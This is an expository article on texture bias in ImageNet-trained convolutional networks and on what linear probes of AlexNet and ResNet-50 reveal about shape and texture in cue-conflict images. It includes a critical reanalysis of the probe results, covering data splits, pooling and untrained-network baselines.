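# Linear decodability of object shape from texture-biased image classifiers

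## Texture bias, cue-conflict images and linear probes

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, such as "tabby cat" or "fire truck". For most of the 2010s the best classifiers were convolutional neural networks, and researchers usually trained them on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web. Its standard competition subset has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. In 2018 a group based in Tübingen reported that these networks recognise objects largely by surface texture. A typical network outputs "elephant" for a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, while nearly everyone says "cat".

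Researchers later froze the weights of texture-biased networks and trained linear classifiers to predict the shape category of cue-conflict images from the networks' internal activity. These classifiers often succeed, in which case shape is said to be linearly decodable from the network. It is less clear what this implies about the features the network has learned, since its activity can contain information that doesn't affect its answers.

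### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional network is a chain of layers, each of which computes a new array of numbers from the previous layer's output. A convolutional layer does this by sliding a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each position. Early filters cover a few pixels and respond to patterns such as edges and colour contrasts. Later filters work on the output of earlier ones, so they cover more of the picture and respond to more complicated patterns. Between convolutions, the network usually sets negative values to zero (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU) and sometimes shrinks the maps by pooling, which summarises a small neighbourhood by its largest or average value.

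A layer's activations, or features, are the numbers it produces for a given image. They are called frozen features after training, when the weights no longer change.

The chain ends in a linear classifier, the final layer. It multiplies the last feature vector by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class, which gives one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores z into probabilities:

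softmax(z)_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Two networks recur in the experiments on shape. The older is AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin and was described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Each unit in a fully connected layer takes input from every unit in the layer below, so the layer's output is a list of numbers rather than a grid of positions. The first two fully connected layers each output 4,096 numbers, and the third, which is the network's final layer, outputs the 1,000 class scores. In the probing literature, "pool3" means the output of the fifth convolutional layer after the third and last max pooling, and "fc6" and "fc7" mean the outputs of the first two fully connected layers, which are the network's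 sixth and seventh layers.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the other network, ResNet-50, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. ResNet-50 starts with a single convolutional layer, conv1, followed by four stages, conv2_x to conv5_x, which contain 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. Each block has three convolutional layers and adds their output to its own input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The maps get smaller and more numerous from stage to stage. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, conv2_x ends with 256 maps of 56 × 56 positions, and conv5_x with 2,048 maps of 7 × 7.

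Then comes the global average pool, which replaces each 7 × 7 map by its mean. About 100,000 numbers become 2,048, and the final layer works from those. Studies that probe ResNet-50 often compare the features just before this step ("pre-pool") with those just after it ("post-pool"). The comparison is interesting because averaging throws away the grid positions, and a shape is an arrangement of parts in space. (It doesn't follow that shape vanishes at this step. By conv5_x a filter covers so much of the picture that a single map could respond to a whole arrangement.)

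### How a cue-conflict image is made

Testing whether a network relies on shape or texture requires images in which the two cues disagree. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate "cat", so a correct classification doesn't show which cue the network relied on. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used an algorithm called style transfer to make a set of images with conflicting cues, which is now the standard test.

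The version they used goes back to Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, who wanted to repaint photographs in the manner of famous artworks. It needs a content image (the cat), a style image (a patch of elephant skin) and an already trained convolutional network. The algorithm starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to reduce a weighted sum of two errors:

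L_total = α · L_content + β · L_style

The content error is the squared difference, position by position, between the activations of the new picture and those of the content image in one fairly deep layer, so reducing it moves the cat's parts into the right places. For the style error, Gatys and colleagues first summarise each layer by its Gram matrix, G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk, where F_ik is the activation of filter i at position k. G_ij is large when filters i and j tend to respond at the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, shuffling the positions in the same way for every map leaves the matrix unchanged. The matrix therefore keeps local patterns and discards their layout, which is close to what people mean by texture. The style error is the squared difference between the Gram matrices of the new picture and those of the style image, summed over several layers.

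The source images were 160 pictures of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 textures, three per category. The categories are five animals (cat, dog, bear, bird and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). The animal textures are close-ups of skin or fur. Man-made objects rarely have a texture of their own, so for these Geirhos and colleagues used photographs of many objects of the same kind, such as many bottles side by side for a "bottle texture". They defined shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette.

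They kept only source pictures that all four networks in their study classified correctly. This was sensible because if a network can't recognize a patch of elephant skin on its own, we learn nothing from how it classifies a cat with that skin. They generated five pictures for each of the 16 × 16 pairs of a shape category and a texture category, 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, the two categories are the same, so there is no conflict. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, call the remaining 1,200 the Geirhos Style-Transfer (GST) dataset.

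The same paper points out some problems with the dataset. Style transfer uses the features of an ImageNet-trained network, so the images are not independent of the kind of model they are supposed to test. The textures are also hard for people to recognize. When the Tübingen group told them to ignore shape and answer by texture, human participants picked the right texture category only 14.2% of the time, against 6.25% for guessing among 16 categories. Shape must have caused some of these errors, but the result suggests that "texture" here is partly a cue that networks can identify and people can't. Style transfer also sometimes fails, and many of the images are hard for both people and networks.

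### Shape match, texture match and shape bias

An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 outputs and the GST dataset has 16 categories. Hermann and colleagues bridge the gap by adding up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes that belong to each category (tabby, Siamese and so on for "cat") and taking the category with the largest total. Each cue-conflict image then has one of three outcomes. The network may give its shape category, its texture category, or some third category that is simply wrong. The shape match is the percentage of images with the first outcome, and the texture match is the percentage with the second. The shape bias leaves the third outcome out:

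shape bias = shape match / (shape match + texture match)

A network below 50% counts as texture-biased, and one above 50% as shape-biased.

For example, Hermann and colleagues trained an AlexNet on center crops, using the middle of each photograph rather than a randomly chosen part. Its shape match was 19.3% and its texture match was 32.1%, so its shape bias was 19.3 / (19.3 + 32.1), or about 37.5%. Of the 1,200 pictures, the network gave the shape category for roughly 230 and the texture category for roughly 385. It gave neither for the other 585 or so, nearly half, and these do not affect the shape bias.

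Two networks can therefore have nearly the same shape bias but differ in how often they get the shape right. Hermann and colleagues tested two AlexNets, one whose convolutional layers were trained on ImageNet's labels and one whose convolutional layers were trained without labels, by recognising altered copies of the same picture as belonging together. Their shape biases were 29.8% and 29.9%, but the label-trained network had a shape match of 17.5% and a texture match of 41.2%, compared with 12.6% and 29.5% for the other. Shape match is the better measure of how often a network gets the shape right, because shape bias only gives the balance between the two cues when the network chooses one of them.

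### The original finding

Geirhos and colleagues ran the cue-conflict test on four ImageNet-trained networks and ten people. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern meant to cut short visual processing, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. Of the human answers that matched the image's shape or texture category, 95.9% followed shape. All four networks were texture-biased, with shape accounting for 17.2% of such answers from VGG-16, 22.1% from ResNet-50, 31.2% from GoogLeNet and 42.9% from AlexNet. In the paper's best-known example, ResNet-50 gave the elephant-skinned cat a 63.9% probability of being an "Indian elephant", and none of its top three guesses was a kind of cat.

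The texture bias was surprising at the time because such networks were commonly thought to assemble edges into parts and parts into whole objects, which would make shape the main cue. The bias isn't built into the architecture, since the same ResNet-50 became shape-biased after training on Stylized ImageNet (SIN), a version of ImageNet repainted in the style of random paintings so that texture no longer predicts the label.

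The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking of humans above networks. AlexNet's 42.9% came from a version written in the software library Caffe, but the Tübingen group later got 25.3% from a version in another library, PyTorch. How the training images are cropped may account for much of the difference. The PyTorch recipe cuts out a random region that can be as small as 8% of the photograph, which often removes most of an object's outline. Hermann and colleagues found that switching from such crops to center crops raised shape bias from 28.2% to 37.5% in their AlexNet and from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50. All of these figures are below 50% and far below the human one.

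These figures also come from old models. In the 2023 review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos advised vision scientists to stop using AlexNet as their default, since computer vision had moved on from it nearly a decade earlier. They reported that some newer networks, such as those trained on pairs of images and text, rely on shape considerably more than the 2018 group, but were still more texture-biased than people in a 2021 comparison of 52 networks. Other researchers have disputed what the cue-conflict test measures.

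### Linear probes

The shape bias depends only on a network's output. To find out what is available inside, researchers use a linear probe, which is a second classifier that they attach to one layer of a finished network. Run a picture through the network, stop at the chosen layer, and call the vector of activations there h. The probe computes

p(label = k | h) = softmax(Wh + b)_k

where W is a matrix of weights with one row per label and b is a list of constants. Training adjusts only W and b. The network that produces h stays frozen, so the probe can't improve the features it works on.

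The experimenter chooses the labels. For the GST dataset they can be the 16 shape categories, so that the probe's target for an elephant-skinned cat is "cat"; a separate probe can use the 16 texture categories. On the 2,048 post-pool features of ResNet-50, such a probe has 16 × 2,048 weights and 16 constants, or 32,784 adjustable numbers. On the full pre-pool features it would have about 1.6 million, far more than the number of cue-conflict images, and could fit its training images by memorising them. The decodability of shape at a layer is therefore the probe's accuracy on held-out images, compared with chance (6.25% here) and a suitable baseline. Chance alone is a weak comparison because even a network with random weights preserves a fair amount of usable information about its input.

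Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named the method and applied it to image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers that take measurements at many points in a network without affecting it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to two 2015 studies of language, which trained classifiers on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio mostly trained their probes to predict ImageNet's own 1,000 classes. In a ResNet-50, probe error fell almost steadily from block to block, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block. They noted that probes could also be trained on other labels to test whether a layer holds information about a chosen factor, which is how shape probes work.

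A small neural network would often score higher than a linear probe. Alain and Bengio's main reason for using a linear probe anyway is that a layer can make information easier to use without adding any. In the strict sense of information theory, no layer can contain more information about the picture than the layer before it, but it can present that information in a more convenient form. (They compare a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the photograph helps someone who needs to run.) The network's final layer is itself linear, so a linear probe measures whether a property is available in a form that the final layer could use. A practical reason is that fitting a linear probe with the usual loss is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum and a low score is unlikely to be an accident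 of training.

Later critics also argued for linear probes on the grounds that a powerful probe can learn the task itself, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the features. Belinkov describes experiments by Hewitt and Liang (2019), who gave probes on language models a control task with random labels, which a probe can solve only by memorising. Nonlinear probes tended to do well on both tasks, while linear probes tended to do well only on the real one. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) objected to restricting probes in this way, arguing that to estimate how much information a representation contains, one should use the most complex probe available. That seems right for that aim, since a linear probe can fail even when the information is present. When a linear probe succeeds, though, it shows that a weighted sum of the features is enough to extract the information.

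### Why the decision and the probe can disagree

A linear probe can recover shape from a texture-biased network because shape bias measures the network's decisions, not what its representation contains. At the last layer before the output, the probe and the network use the same vector h and differ only in the weights they apply to it. Suppose h includes a number s that is high when the outline is a cat's and a number t that is high when the skin is an elephant's. Suppose also that the final layer computes the "cat" score as 1 × s and the "elephant" score as 3 × t. For a cue-conflict image with s = t = 1, "elephant" wins by 3 to 1. For a normal photograph of a cat, t is about zero and "cat" wins, so ordinary training does not correct the imbalance in the weights. A probe trained on cue-conflict images with shape labels will learn to rely on s and ignore t, because texture barely helps predict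 those labels. It therefore identifies the cat in images that the network classifies as "elephant".

A probe on an earlier layer, such as pool3 in AlexNet, can also decode shape that the classifier doesn't use, because the layers in between may discard it before it reaches the final layer.

The probe's high accuracy is not directly comparable with the network's low shape match. The probe was trained on cue-conflict images with the shape category as its target, while the network was trained without such images and without that target. Some of the gap is bound to come from this difference alone.

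It helps, then, to distinguish whether a layer contains shape information, whether that information is easy to read out, and whether the network uses it. A linear probe that succeeds on held-out images shows that the information is present and gives strong evidence that it is easy to read out, but almost no evidence that the network uses it. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing and cites a study by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), who built training sets in which a certain linguistic property was of no use for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the trained models' representations.

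## Decoding shape and texture from AlexNet and ResNet-50

Hermann and colleagues tested whether two texture-biased networks still encode the shape of a cue-conflict image in their late layers. An earlier version of the paper, Hermann and Kornblith's *Exploring the Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), explained the idea with a fabric salesman who may file an armchair under "velvet" while knowing that it is an armchair. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) cites the result to support the point that a network's intermediate layers may encode shape even when the network classifies by texture.

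### Separate probes for shape and texture

Both networks were trained on center crops of ImageNet images. The AlexNet is the one from the worked example above. The ResNet-50 comes from a different training run than the center-crop ResNet-50 mentioned earlier, and its shape bias is 25.9%, compared with 28.4% for the earlier network. It has a shape match of 15.7% and a texture match of 44.9%, and it correctly classifies 70.6% of ImageNet's validation photographs.

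Hermann and colleagues froze both networks and recorded their activations for the GST images at pool3, fc6 and fc7 in AlexNet, and before and after the global average pool in ResNet-50. At each of these five places, they trained one linear probe on the 16 shape categories and another on the 16 texture categories. For each probe, they first searched for a learning rate that worked well, then tried several strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorising. They repeated this process on five splits of the images into training and validation sets and averaged the five accuracies.

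The GST dataset suits the test because it pairs each shape category equally often with every other texture category and leaves out images in which shape and texture agree. A probe that used only texture could at best rule out one of the 16 shape categories, which would raise its accuracy from 6.25% (chance) to about 6.7%. A high score on shape therefore can't come from texture.

| Network and layer | Shape probe | Texture probe | Network's own shape match | Network's own texture match |
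|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, pool3 | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50, pre-pool | 66.2% | 80.9% | 15.7% | 44.9% |

The probes classify shape correctly about four times as often as the networks do. Part of that advantage comes from the probes' different training. The texture columns give a rough idea of how much, because the probes also classify texture correctly about twice as often as the networks do, even though texture is the cue these networks favour.

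AlexNet's classifications match the texture category more often than the shape category, but the shape probe on pool3 outperforms the texture probe by 12 points. ResNet-50's classifications also match the texture category more often, and its texture probe outperforms its shape probe.

The probe accuracies are also slightly inflated, because Hermann and Kornblith report the highest validation accuracy each probe reached during training and describe no third set of images on which to confirm it. With about 480 validation images per split, sampling error is around two percentage points, so choosing the highest accuracy might add a point or two. That would matter for small differences between neighbouring layers, but it hardly affects the gap of more than 50 points between the shape probes and the networks' own shape match.

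### From layer to layer

The experiment first covered only the five places listed above. After two reviewers asked about the other layers, Hermann and colleagues probed every layer of AlexNet. Throughout the convolutional layers, the shape probe is more accurate than the texture probe, and its accuracy varies less from layer to layer. Texture accuracy rises through the convolutional layers and continues to rise in the fully connected layers, where shape accuracy drops markedly.

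The rise in texture decodability through the layers makes sense for a network that distinguishes many of its categories by surface texture. Elephant skin, for example, differs from bear fur in combinations of edges and colours. The later layers compute these combinations, which a linear probe can't form on its own.

In ResNet-50, shape accuracy is lower after the global average pool than before it. Hermann and Kornblith concluded from this drop, and from results in AlexNet's fully connected layers, that the classification layers "remove shape information".

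The layer at which shape becomes harder to decode matters for explaining why the networks classify by texture. If shape were as easy to decode from fc7 as from pool3, the final layer's weights would be the only likely cause, as in the example of the "cat" and "elephant" scores above. But decodability falls before the final layer, which suggests that the final layer receives less usable shape information.

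### The dispute over "remove"

In the public reviews of the paper by Hermann and colleagues, one reviewer asked what exactly "remove" meant. The reviewer supposed that a last layer can only favour some of the earlier representations over others, not alter them. The reviewer also saw no reason to probe only three places in AlexNet and two in ResNet-50, and advised more modest conclusions.

The authors replied that they meant shape becomes less decodable. Shape is easier to decode from pool3 than from the fully connected layers, and easier to decode from each fully connected layer's input than from its output. In the same reply they described shape as "down-weighted", a milder term, and promised to clarify the text, but the published paper kept the original sentence.

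The reviewer's objection holds for the final layer, but the claim also concerned the layers before it. AlexNet's fc6 and fc7 compute new vectors, so they can discard shape information before the final layer. The reply does not establish whether this information is missing from fc7 or only harder for a linear probe to find.

In the earlier example, the number s is high for a cat's outline and t is high for an elephant's skin. A layer might shrink s to a tenth of its former size. This would lose no information, since a probe could multiply s by ten. But weight decay penalises the large weights this requires, and the probe has only about 700 training images to learn to pick out a faint signal among thousands of stronger ones. Its accuracy would probably fall, and it would be correct to describe shape as "down-weighted".

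A layer might also combine s and t in a way that no linear probe can undo. Suppose a unit with a ReLU computes max(0, s − t). For an ordinary photograph of a cat, with s = 1 and t = 0, the unit outputs 1. For the cat with elephant skin, with s = t = 1, it outputs 0, the same as for a picture without a cat. The unit loses the shape, but only when the cues conflict. Results from probing only GST images therefore don't show whether fc7 also loses the shape of objects in ordinary photographs.

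The number of dimensions may also contribute to the fall from pool3 to fc6, because a smaller vector gives a linear probe fewer directions to work with. AlexNet's pool3 has 9,216 dimensions (256 maps of 6 × 6 positions), while fc6 and fc7 have 4,096 each. Since fc6 and fc7 are the same size, the number of dimensions can't explain the further fall from fc6 to fc7.

At ResNet-50's pool the reduction is much larger, from 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 numbers to 2,048. The pool is a simple average, so one can work out what a linear probe stands to lose. Write h_cp for the activation of map c at position p. The pool computes

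m_c = (1/49) Σ_p h_cp

and a probe on the pooled features, with weights w_c, computes for each category

Σ_c w_c m_c = Σ_c Σ_p (w_c / 49) h_cp

The right-hand side is a probe on the features before the pool, restricted to give all 49 positions of a map the same weight. Every post-pool probe therefore has an exact pre-pool equivalent, but most pre-pool probes have no post-pool equivalent. With unlimited training data, the best pre-pool probe would do at least as well as the best post-pool probe. With a few hundred images it could do worse, because it overfits more easily. So one should expect decoding accuracy to fall somewhat at this step for almost any property, whatever the network has learned about shape.

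The drop suggests that part of the pre-pool probe's accuracy came from the position of the activations in the frame. Position can help identify a shape, but it can also help identify a particular image from the probe's training set, and the way Hermann and colleagues split their images makes that a real possibility.

### Source pictures on both sides of the split

All the GST images come from source pictures of ten objects and three textures per category. For each split, Hermann and colleagues held out one shape exemplar and one texture exemplar (each a single source picture) and checked that every category remained in the training set. They used the same splits for both tasks. They wanted the probes to have to generalise to new exemplars of each shape and texture. The validation set contained 483 images on average, or 40.3% of the data.

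The size of the validation set is informative. If it contained only images whose two source pictures were both new, it would make up 1/10 × 1/3 of the dataset, or about 40 images. If it contained every image with *either* a held-out shape exemplar or a held-out texture exemplar, its expected share would be

1 − (9/10 × 2/3) = 0.40

or 480 images out of 1,200. That is within three images of the published average. (The calculation assumes one held-out exemplar per category, since holding out one picture from the whole stock would give a far smaller set.) The published size of the training set, 716 images, fits as well, because the two sets together then account for the whole dataset.

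On this reading, the validation images fall into three very unequal groups:

| Object picture | Texture picture | Expected images | Share of validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| seen in training | new | 360 | 75.0% |
| new | seen in training | 80 | 16.7% |
| new | new | 40 | 8.3% |

Three quarters of the validation images thus reuse an object picture that the shape probe was trained on in other textures, but five sixths of them have a texture picture that the texture probe was never trained on. These fractions are calculated from the published description and do not appear in the paper, though it is hard to see how else to arrive at 40.3%.

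This strongly favours the shape probe. A probe that had learned nothing general about cats or cars, and only recognised the 144 object pictures in its training set, would be right on the 75% of validation images that reuse one of them and would guess on the rest, scoring about 77% overall. AlexNet's shape probe scored 77.9% and ResNet-50's scored 66.2%. A texture probe that only recognised the 32 known texture pictures and guessed otherwise would score about 22%, whereas the texture probes for AlexNet and ResNet-50 scored 65.6% and 80.9%, respectively.

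The texture scores therefore imply that the probes generalised to new texture pictures. Even if the probes were right on every image with a known texture picture, they must have been right on at least 59% of the images with a new one for AlexNet, and at least 77% for ResNet-50. The shape scores do not guarantee this, because AlexNet's average is compatible with any accuracy from 12% to 100% on new object pictures, and ResNet-50's with any accuracy.

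Recognising a known cat picture under a new texture is still not trivial, because the probe has to rely on what remains after a complete change of surface, which is mostly the arrangement of contours. This is a kind of shape information, but it may be specific to one picture rather than general to cats. Style transfer keeps the parts of the object in the same places, so a probe with separate weights for every position could recognise a known picture by where its contours fall.

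Two of the layer results fit this suspicion. In AlexNet, the shape probe already beats the texture probe in the first convolutional layer, where each filter covers 11 × 11 pixels and no unit can respond to a whole cat. In ResNet-50, shape accuracy falls at the step that discards position information, which a stencil would rely on. Neither result proves that the probes work this way, because decoding genuine shape would also rely on position.

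Comparisons between shape and texture at the same layer are the least reliable. AlexNet's pool3 accuracies of 77.9% for shape and 65.6% for texture are not good evidence that it encodes shape better than texture. Comparisons of the same cue between layers or networks are safer, because every probe for that cue used the same split. The opposite trends for shape and texture in AlexNet's fully connected layers therefore still hold, as does the contrast between the networks, with AlexNet 12 points ahead on shape and ResNet-50 15 points ahead on texture. Separate accuracies for the roughly 120 validation images with a new object picture would resolve much of the remaining uncertainty.

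### BagNet-17

The shape labels might also be readable from small local details that survive style transfer, such as an ear or a piece of tyre. Hermann and colleagues addressed this with BagNet-17, a variant of ResNet-50 in which each unit receives input from a patch of at most 17 × 17 pixels. It adds up the evidence from all the patches regardless of their arrangement. Geirhos and colleagues had shown that, on ordinary photographs, BagNet-17's five best guesses included the correct ImageNet label 80.3% of the time, compared with 92.9% for a normal ResNet-50.

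The control comes from a companion experiment, in which Hermann and colleagues trained whole networks on the GST images from scratch instead of probing frozen ones. AlexNet and ResNet-50 were both substantially more accurate on shape than on texture. The splits were the same as for the probes, so the reused object pictures probably helped shape accuracy here too. BagNet-17 did better on texture, even though the split favours shape. Hermann and colleagues took this to suggest that classifying shape in these images requires global features.

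That seems right for local details but not for a stencil, because BagNet-17 ignores the arrangement of its patches and so couldn't match a stencil either. The control also tests what a network can learn from cue-conflict images, which is not quite the same as what its features encode after ImageNet training.

Hermann and colleagues repeated the companion experiment with Navon figures, in which a large letter (the shape) is built from small copies of another letter (the texture). They held out three of the small letters for the shape task and three of the large letters for the texture task, so neither cue had an advantage. AlexNet still learned shape faster than texture, and BagNet-17 again did worse on shape. The finding that ordinary convolutional networks learn shape at least as easily as texture therefore doesn't depend on the GST split alone.

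### What the texture labels stand for

ResNet-50's texture probe scored 80.9%, but people named the textures correctly only 14.2% of the time, so the probe's score measures "texture" only in a loose sense.

The more serious problem is that style transfer uses features from a network trained on ImageNet. It is therefore less surprising that shape and texture can both be linearly decoded from another ImageNet classifier than it would be if the images had been made without such a network.

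*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) notes that the texture cues also carry colour and local shape structure, including contours and parts of silhouettes, and gives the examples of a boat with a chair texture and an airplane with a clock texture. The textures of man-made objects are photographs of many such objects together, so a probe might identify the texture label "clock" from small round dials. Some of the texture accuracy could therefore come from decoding shape at a smaller scale.

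### Probes on images with separate sources

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of reused pictures. They drew handwritten digits with textured strokes, kept the training and test digits separate, and trained linear probes to classify the digit from frozen features. They used ten kinds of features, including raw pixels and features from ResNet-50, several newer networks and two networks with random weights.

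The experiment varied how often the texture matched the digit in the probes' training images. When it matched only at the chance rate of 10%, the probes correctly classified the digit in 58.9% of the test images with conflicting cues. So linear probes can recover shape from digits they weren't trained on. But this figure is an average over all ten kinds of features, including raw pixels and features from random networks, so it doesn't measure what ImageNet training adds.

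When the texture always matched the digit during probe training, accuracy on the conflicting images fell to 0.5%, and the probes predicted the digit associated with the texture 97.5% of the time. Park and colleagues used the same frozen features, so the drop came entirely from the images on which they trained the probes. The high shape scores of Hermann and colleagues therefore depend on training images in which texture is useless for predicting shape. In ImageNet's photographs, texture does help predict shape, which is one reason a final layer trained on them may weight the same features differently.

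Park and colleagues found a similar drop, from 56.9% to 11.4%, when they laid artificial textures over small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The photographs keep some of their natural texture under the overlay, so the result concerns object recognition and only indirectly shape.

### Nearest neighbors

Hermann and colleagues also tried a read-out that learns no weights, unlike a linear probe, which learns which directions in the feature space matter for its labels. For each GST image, they found the five nearest other images by Euclidean distance between feature vectors and classified the image by whether these neighbors shared its shape category, its texture category, both or neither. They excluded candidates made from the same object or texture picture as the image being classified, so that images could not match just because they shared a source.

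The networks come from their experiments on training objectives and are not the two center-crop networks probed above. Some were trained with ImageNet's labels, and others without labels, by detecting how far a picture was rotated ("rotation"), by recognising altered copies of the same picture ("exemplar"), or as part of an image-generating system called BigBiGAN. The features come from pool3 in AlexNet and from the layer just before the output in ResNet-50.

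| Network and training | Same shape | Same texture | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, labels | 10.2% | 12.6% | 1.4% | 75.8% |
| AlexNet, rotation | 13.4% | 10.2% | 1.8% | 74.7% |
| AlexNet, exemplar | 3.6% | 30.6% | 1.6% | 64.3% |
| ResNet-50, labels | 4.3% | 60.5% | 2.2% | 33.0% |
| ResNet-50, rotation | 3.3% | 42.7% | 1.0% | 53.0% |
| ResNet-50, exemplar | 0.3% | 40.8% | 0.3% | 58.6% |
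| ResNet-50, BigBiGAN | 15.9% | 34.9% | 4.6% | 44.6% |

About nine tenths of the candidates share neither category with a given image, so randomly chosen neighbors would almost always produce "neither". Compared with that baseline, AlexNet's figures of 10% and 13% indicate a little grouping by shape and by texture. In the label-trained ResNet-50, distances depend mostly on texture and very little on shape.

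These numbers are far below the probe accuracies of 66% to 78% for shape. This may be partly because the shape probes did well mainly on known pictures, which the neighbor test excludes. But AlexNet's texture figure drops just as steeply, from 65.6% with a probe to 12.6% with neighbors (14.0% including images that match on both shape and texture). Most of the texture probe's validation images already had new textures, so the texture drop must come largely from the read-out. Euclidean distance weights each direction in the feature space by how much the activations vary along it, so a cue confined to a few directions of small variation barely affects it, while a probe can give those directions large weights. The same is probably true of shape, though the published numbers don't show how much of the drop it explains.

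Later work on newer networks supports this account. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, learned a matrix Q that turns a frozen feature vector h into z = Qh, and divided z into a content block, a style block and a remainder. They trained Q so that images of the same scene in two artistic styles have similar content blocks, and images of two scenes in the same style have similar style blocks. They then searched for nearest neighbors among held-out images within each block.

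Saha and colleagues measure selectivity for content by taking the share of an image's 99 nearest neighbors in the content block that show the same scene and dividing it by the corresponding share in the style block. A ratio of 1 means no separation. In Swin-Base, a transformer network for images, the ratio was 1.02 when Q could only sort the existing units into blocks, 2.56 when Q could rotate the feature space, and 5.26 when Q could also stretch it within limits. Content and style thus overlap in the individual units, but a linear map can largely separate them. On the cue-conflict images, silhouettes and edge drawings of the Tübingen group, the content block was selective for shape and the style block for texture.

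The pattern held for several families of networks, including VGG, but not for ResNets. Nearest neighbors in ResNet features rarely shared a style, whichever kind of map Saha and colleagues used. This is compatible with the table above, in which the label-trained ResNet-50 groups images by texture more strongly than any other network, because style and texture differ here. A style in Saha and colleagues' images is the look of an artwork, including its palette, while a GST texture belongs to an object category such as "elephant". Training on ImageNet's labels favors making elephant skin prominent in a network's last features, but does little to favor brushwork.

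## What a probe finds in an untrained network

A probe's accuracy reflects both what a network has learned and what image information its architecture preserves even without training. Training the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights helps separate the two. Hermann and colleagues report no such baseline for the GST images, so it is unclear how much of the probes' 66% to 78% accuracy on shape comes from ImageNet training. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) reports this baseline for simpler artificial images, on which the untrained networks scored well above chance.

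### Two sets of artificial pictures

Hermann and Lampinen wanted to control how each feature of a picture relates to its label, which is impossible with ImageNet's photographs. Their first dataset consists of Navon figures, which are large letters built from small ones. Hermann and colleagues had also used these figures. Hermann and Lampinen drew every pair of different letters at five positions, which gave 3,250 pictures, and rotated the large and small letters independently by up to 45 degrees either way.

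The second set, Trifeature, varies shape, texture and colour independently. Each picture shows one of ten shapes, such as a triangle or a trapezoid, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. A patch of 10 × 10 pixels is enough to identify the texture, while the shape can extend over 128 × 128 pixels.

For each task, Hermann and Lampinen held out three values of every other feature, so a network trained to classify colour was tested on shapes and textures absent from its training data. That leaves 23 letters in the Navon set (chance is 4.3%) and seven values per feature in Trifeature (chance is 14.3%). The target feature itself varies little, however. Every triangle has the same outline apart from position and rotation, so decoding shape here means recognising a known outline. This is easier than recognising a category of outlines, such as the ten cats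 in the GST dataset, which all differ.

They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify one feature, froze the weights, and trained linear probes for all the features at the same places Hermann and colleagues probed. They also probed both architectures at their random initial weights. For each probe, they tried 36 combinations of learning rate and weight decay and kept the highest validation accuracy. Selecting the highest makes all the scores a little too high, but should matter less for the comparison between trained and untrained networks.

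### Before training

The probes identified both the large and the small letters of the Navon figures from pool3 of an untrained AlexNet with more than 60% accuracy, about 14 times chance. In an untrained ResNet-50, they reached about 25% before the global average pool and slightly less after it. On the Trifeature pictures, colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of both networks, shape was less decodable, and texture was the least decodable.

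Random weights can still be useful to a probe. A random filter responds more strongly to some local patterns than to others, and because it slides across the whole picture, its feature map keeps their layout. The layers also need a nonlinear step, such as the ReLU. Without one, a stack of random layers would amount to a single linear map, and a linear probe on its output could do no better than a linear probe on the pixels. With the ReLU, the layers compute thousands of nonlinear functions of the picture, and the probe can pick a useful combination. Alain and Bengio had already observed this on handwritten digits, where probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network, and the first ReLU made the biggest difference.

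ResNet-50 may score lower because it is deeper, with pictures passing through 49 random convolutional layers instead of AlexNet's five. The probe also has to fit about 100,000 features using a few thousand pictures, so it overfits more easily.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that untrained networks share dimensions of object representation far more than chance would predict. Some of what vision networks have in common therefore comes from their architectures and the images.

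### After training

Hermann and Lampinen call a feature enhanced if training makes it more decodable than it was in the untrained network, and suppressed if less. In both architectures, training enhanced the target feature unless its decodability was already at ceiling, and the feature became highly decodable from every layer they probed. Training partially suppressed the other features, but they remained decodable above chance.

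A network trained only to classify texture still carries decodable shape, though less than it did before training. So decoding shape at well above chance from a texture-biased ImageNet network doesn't show that the network learned to represent shape. ImageNet training may have made shape more decodable, since shape helps predict ImageNet's labels, or less decodable than it was in the untrained network, and AlexNet's 77.9% is compatible with both.

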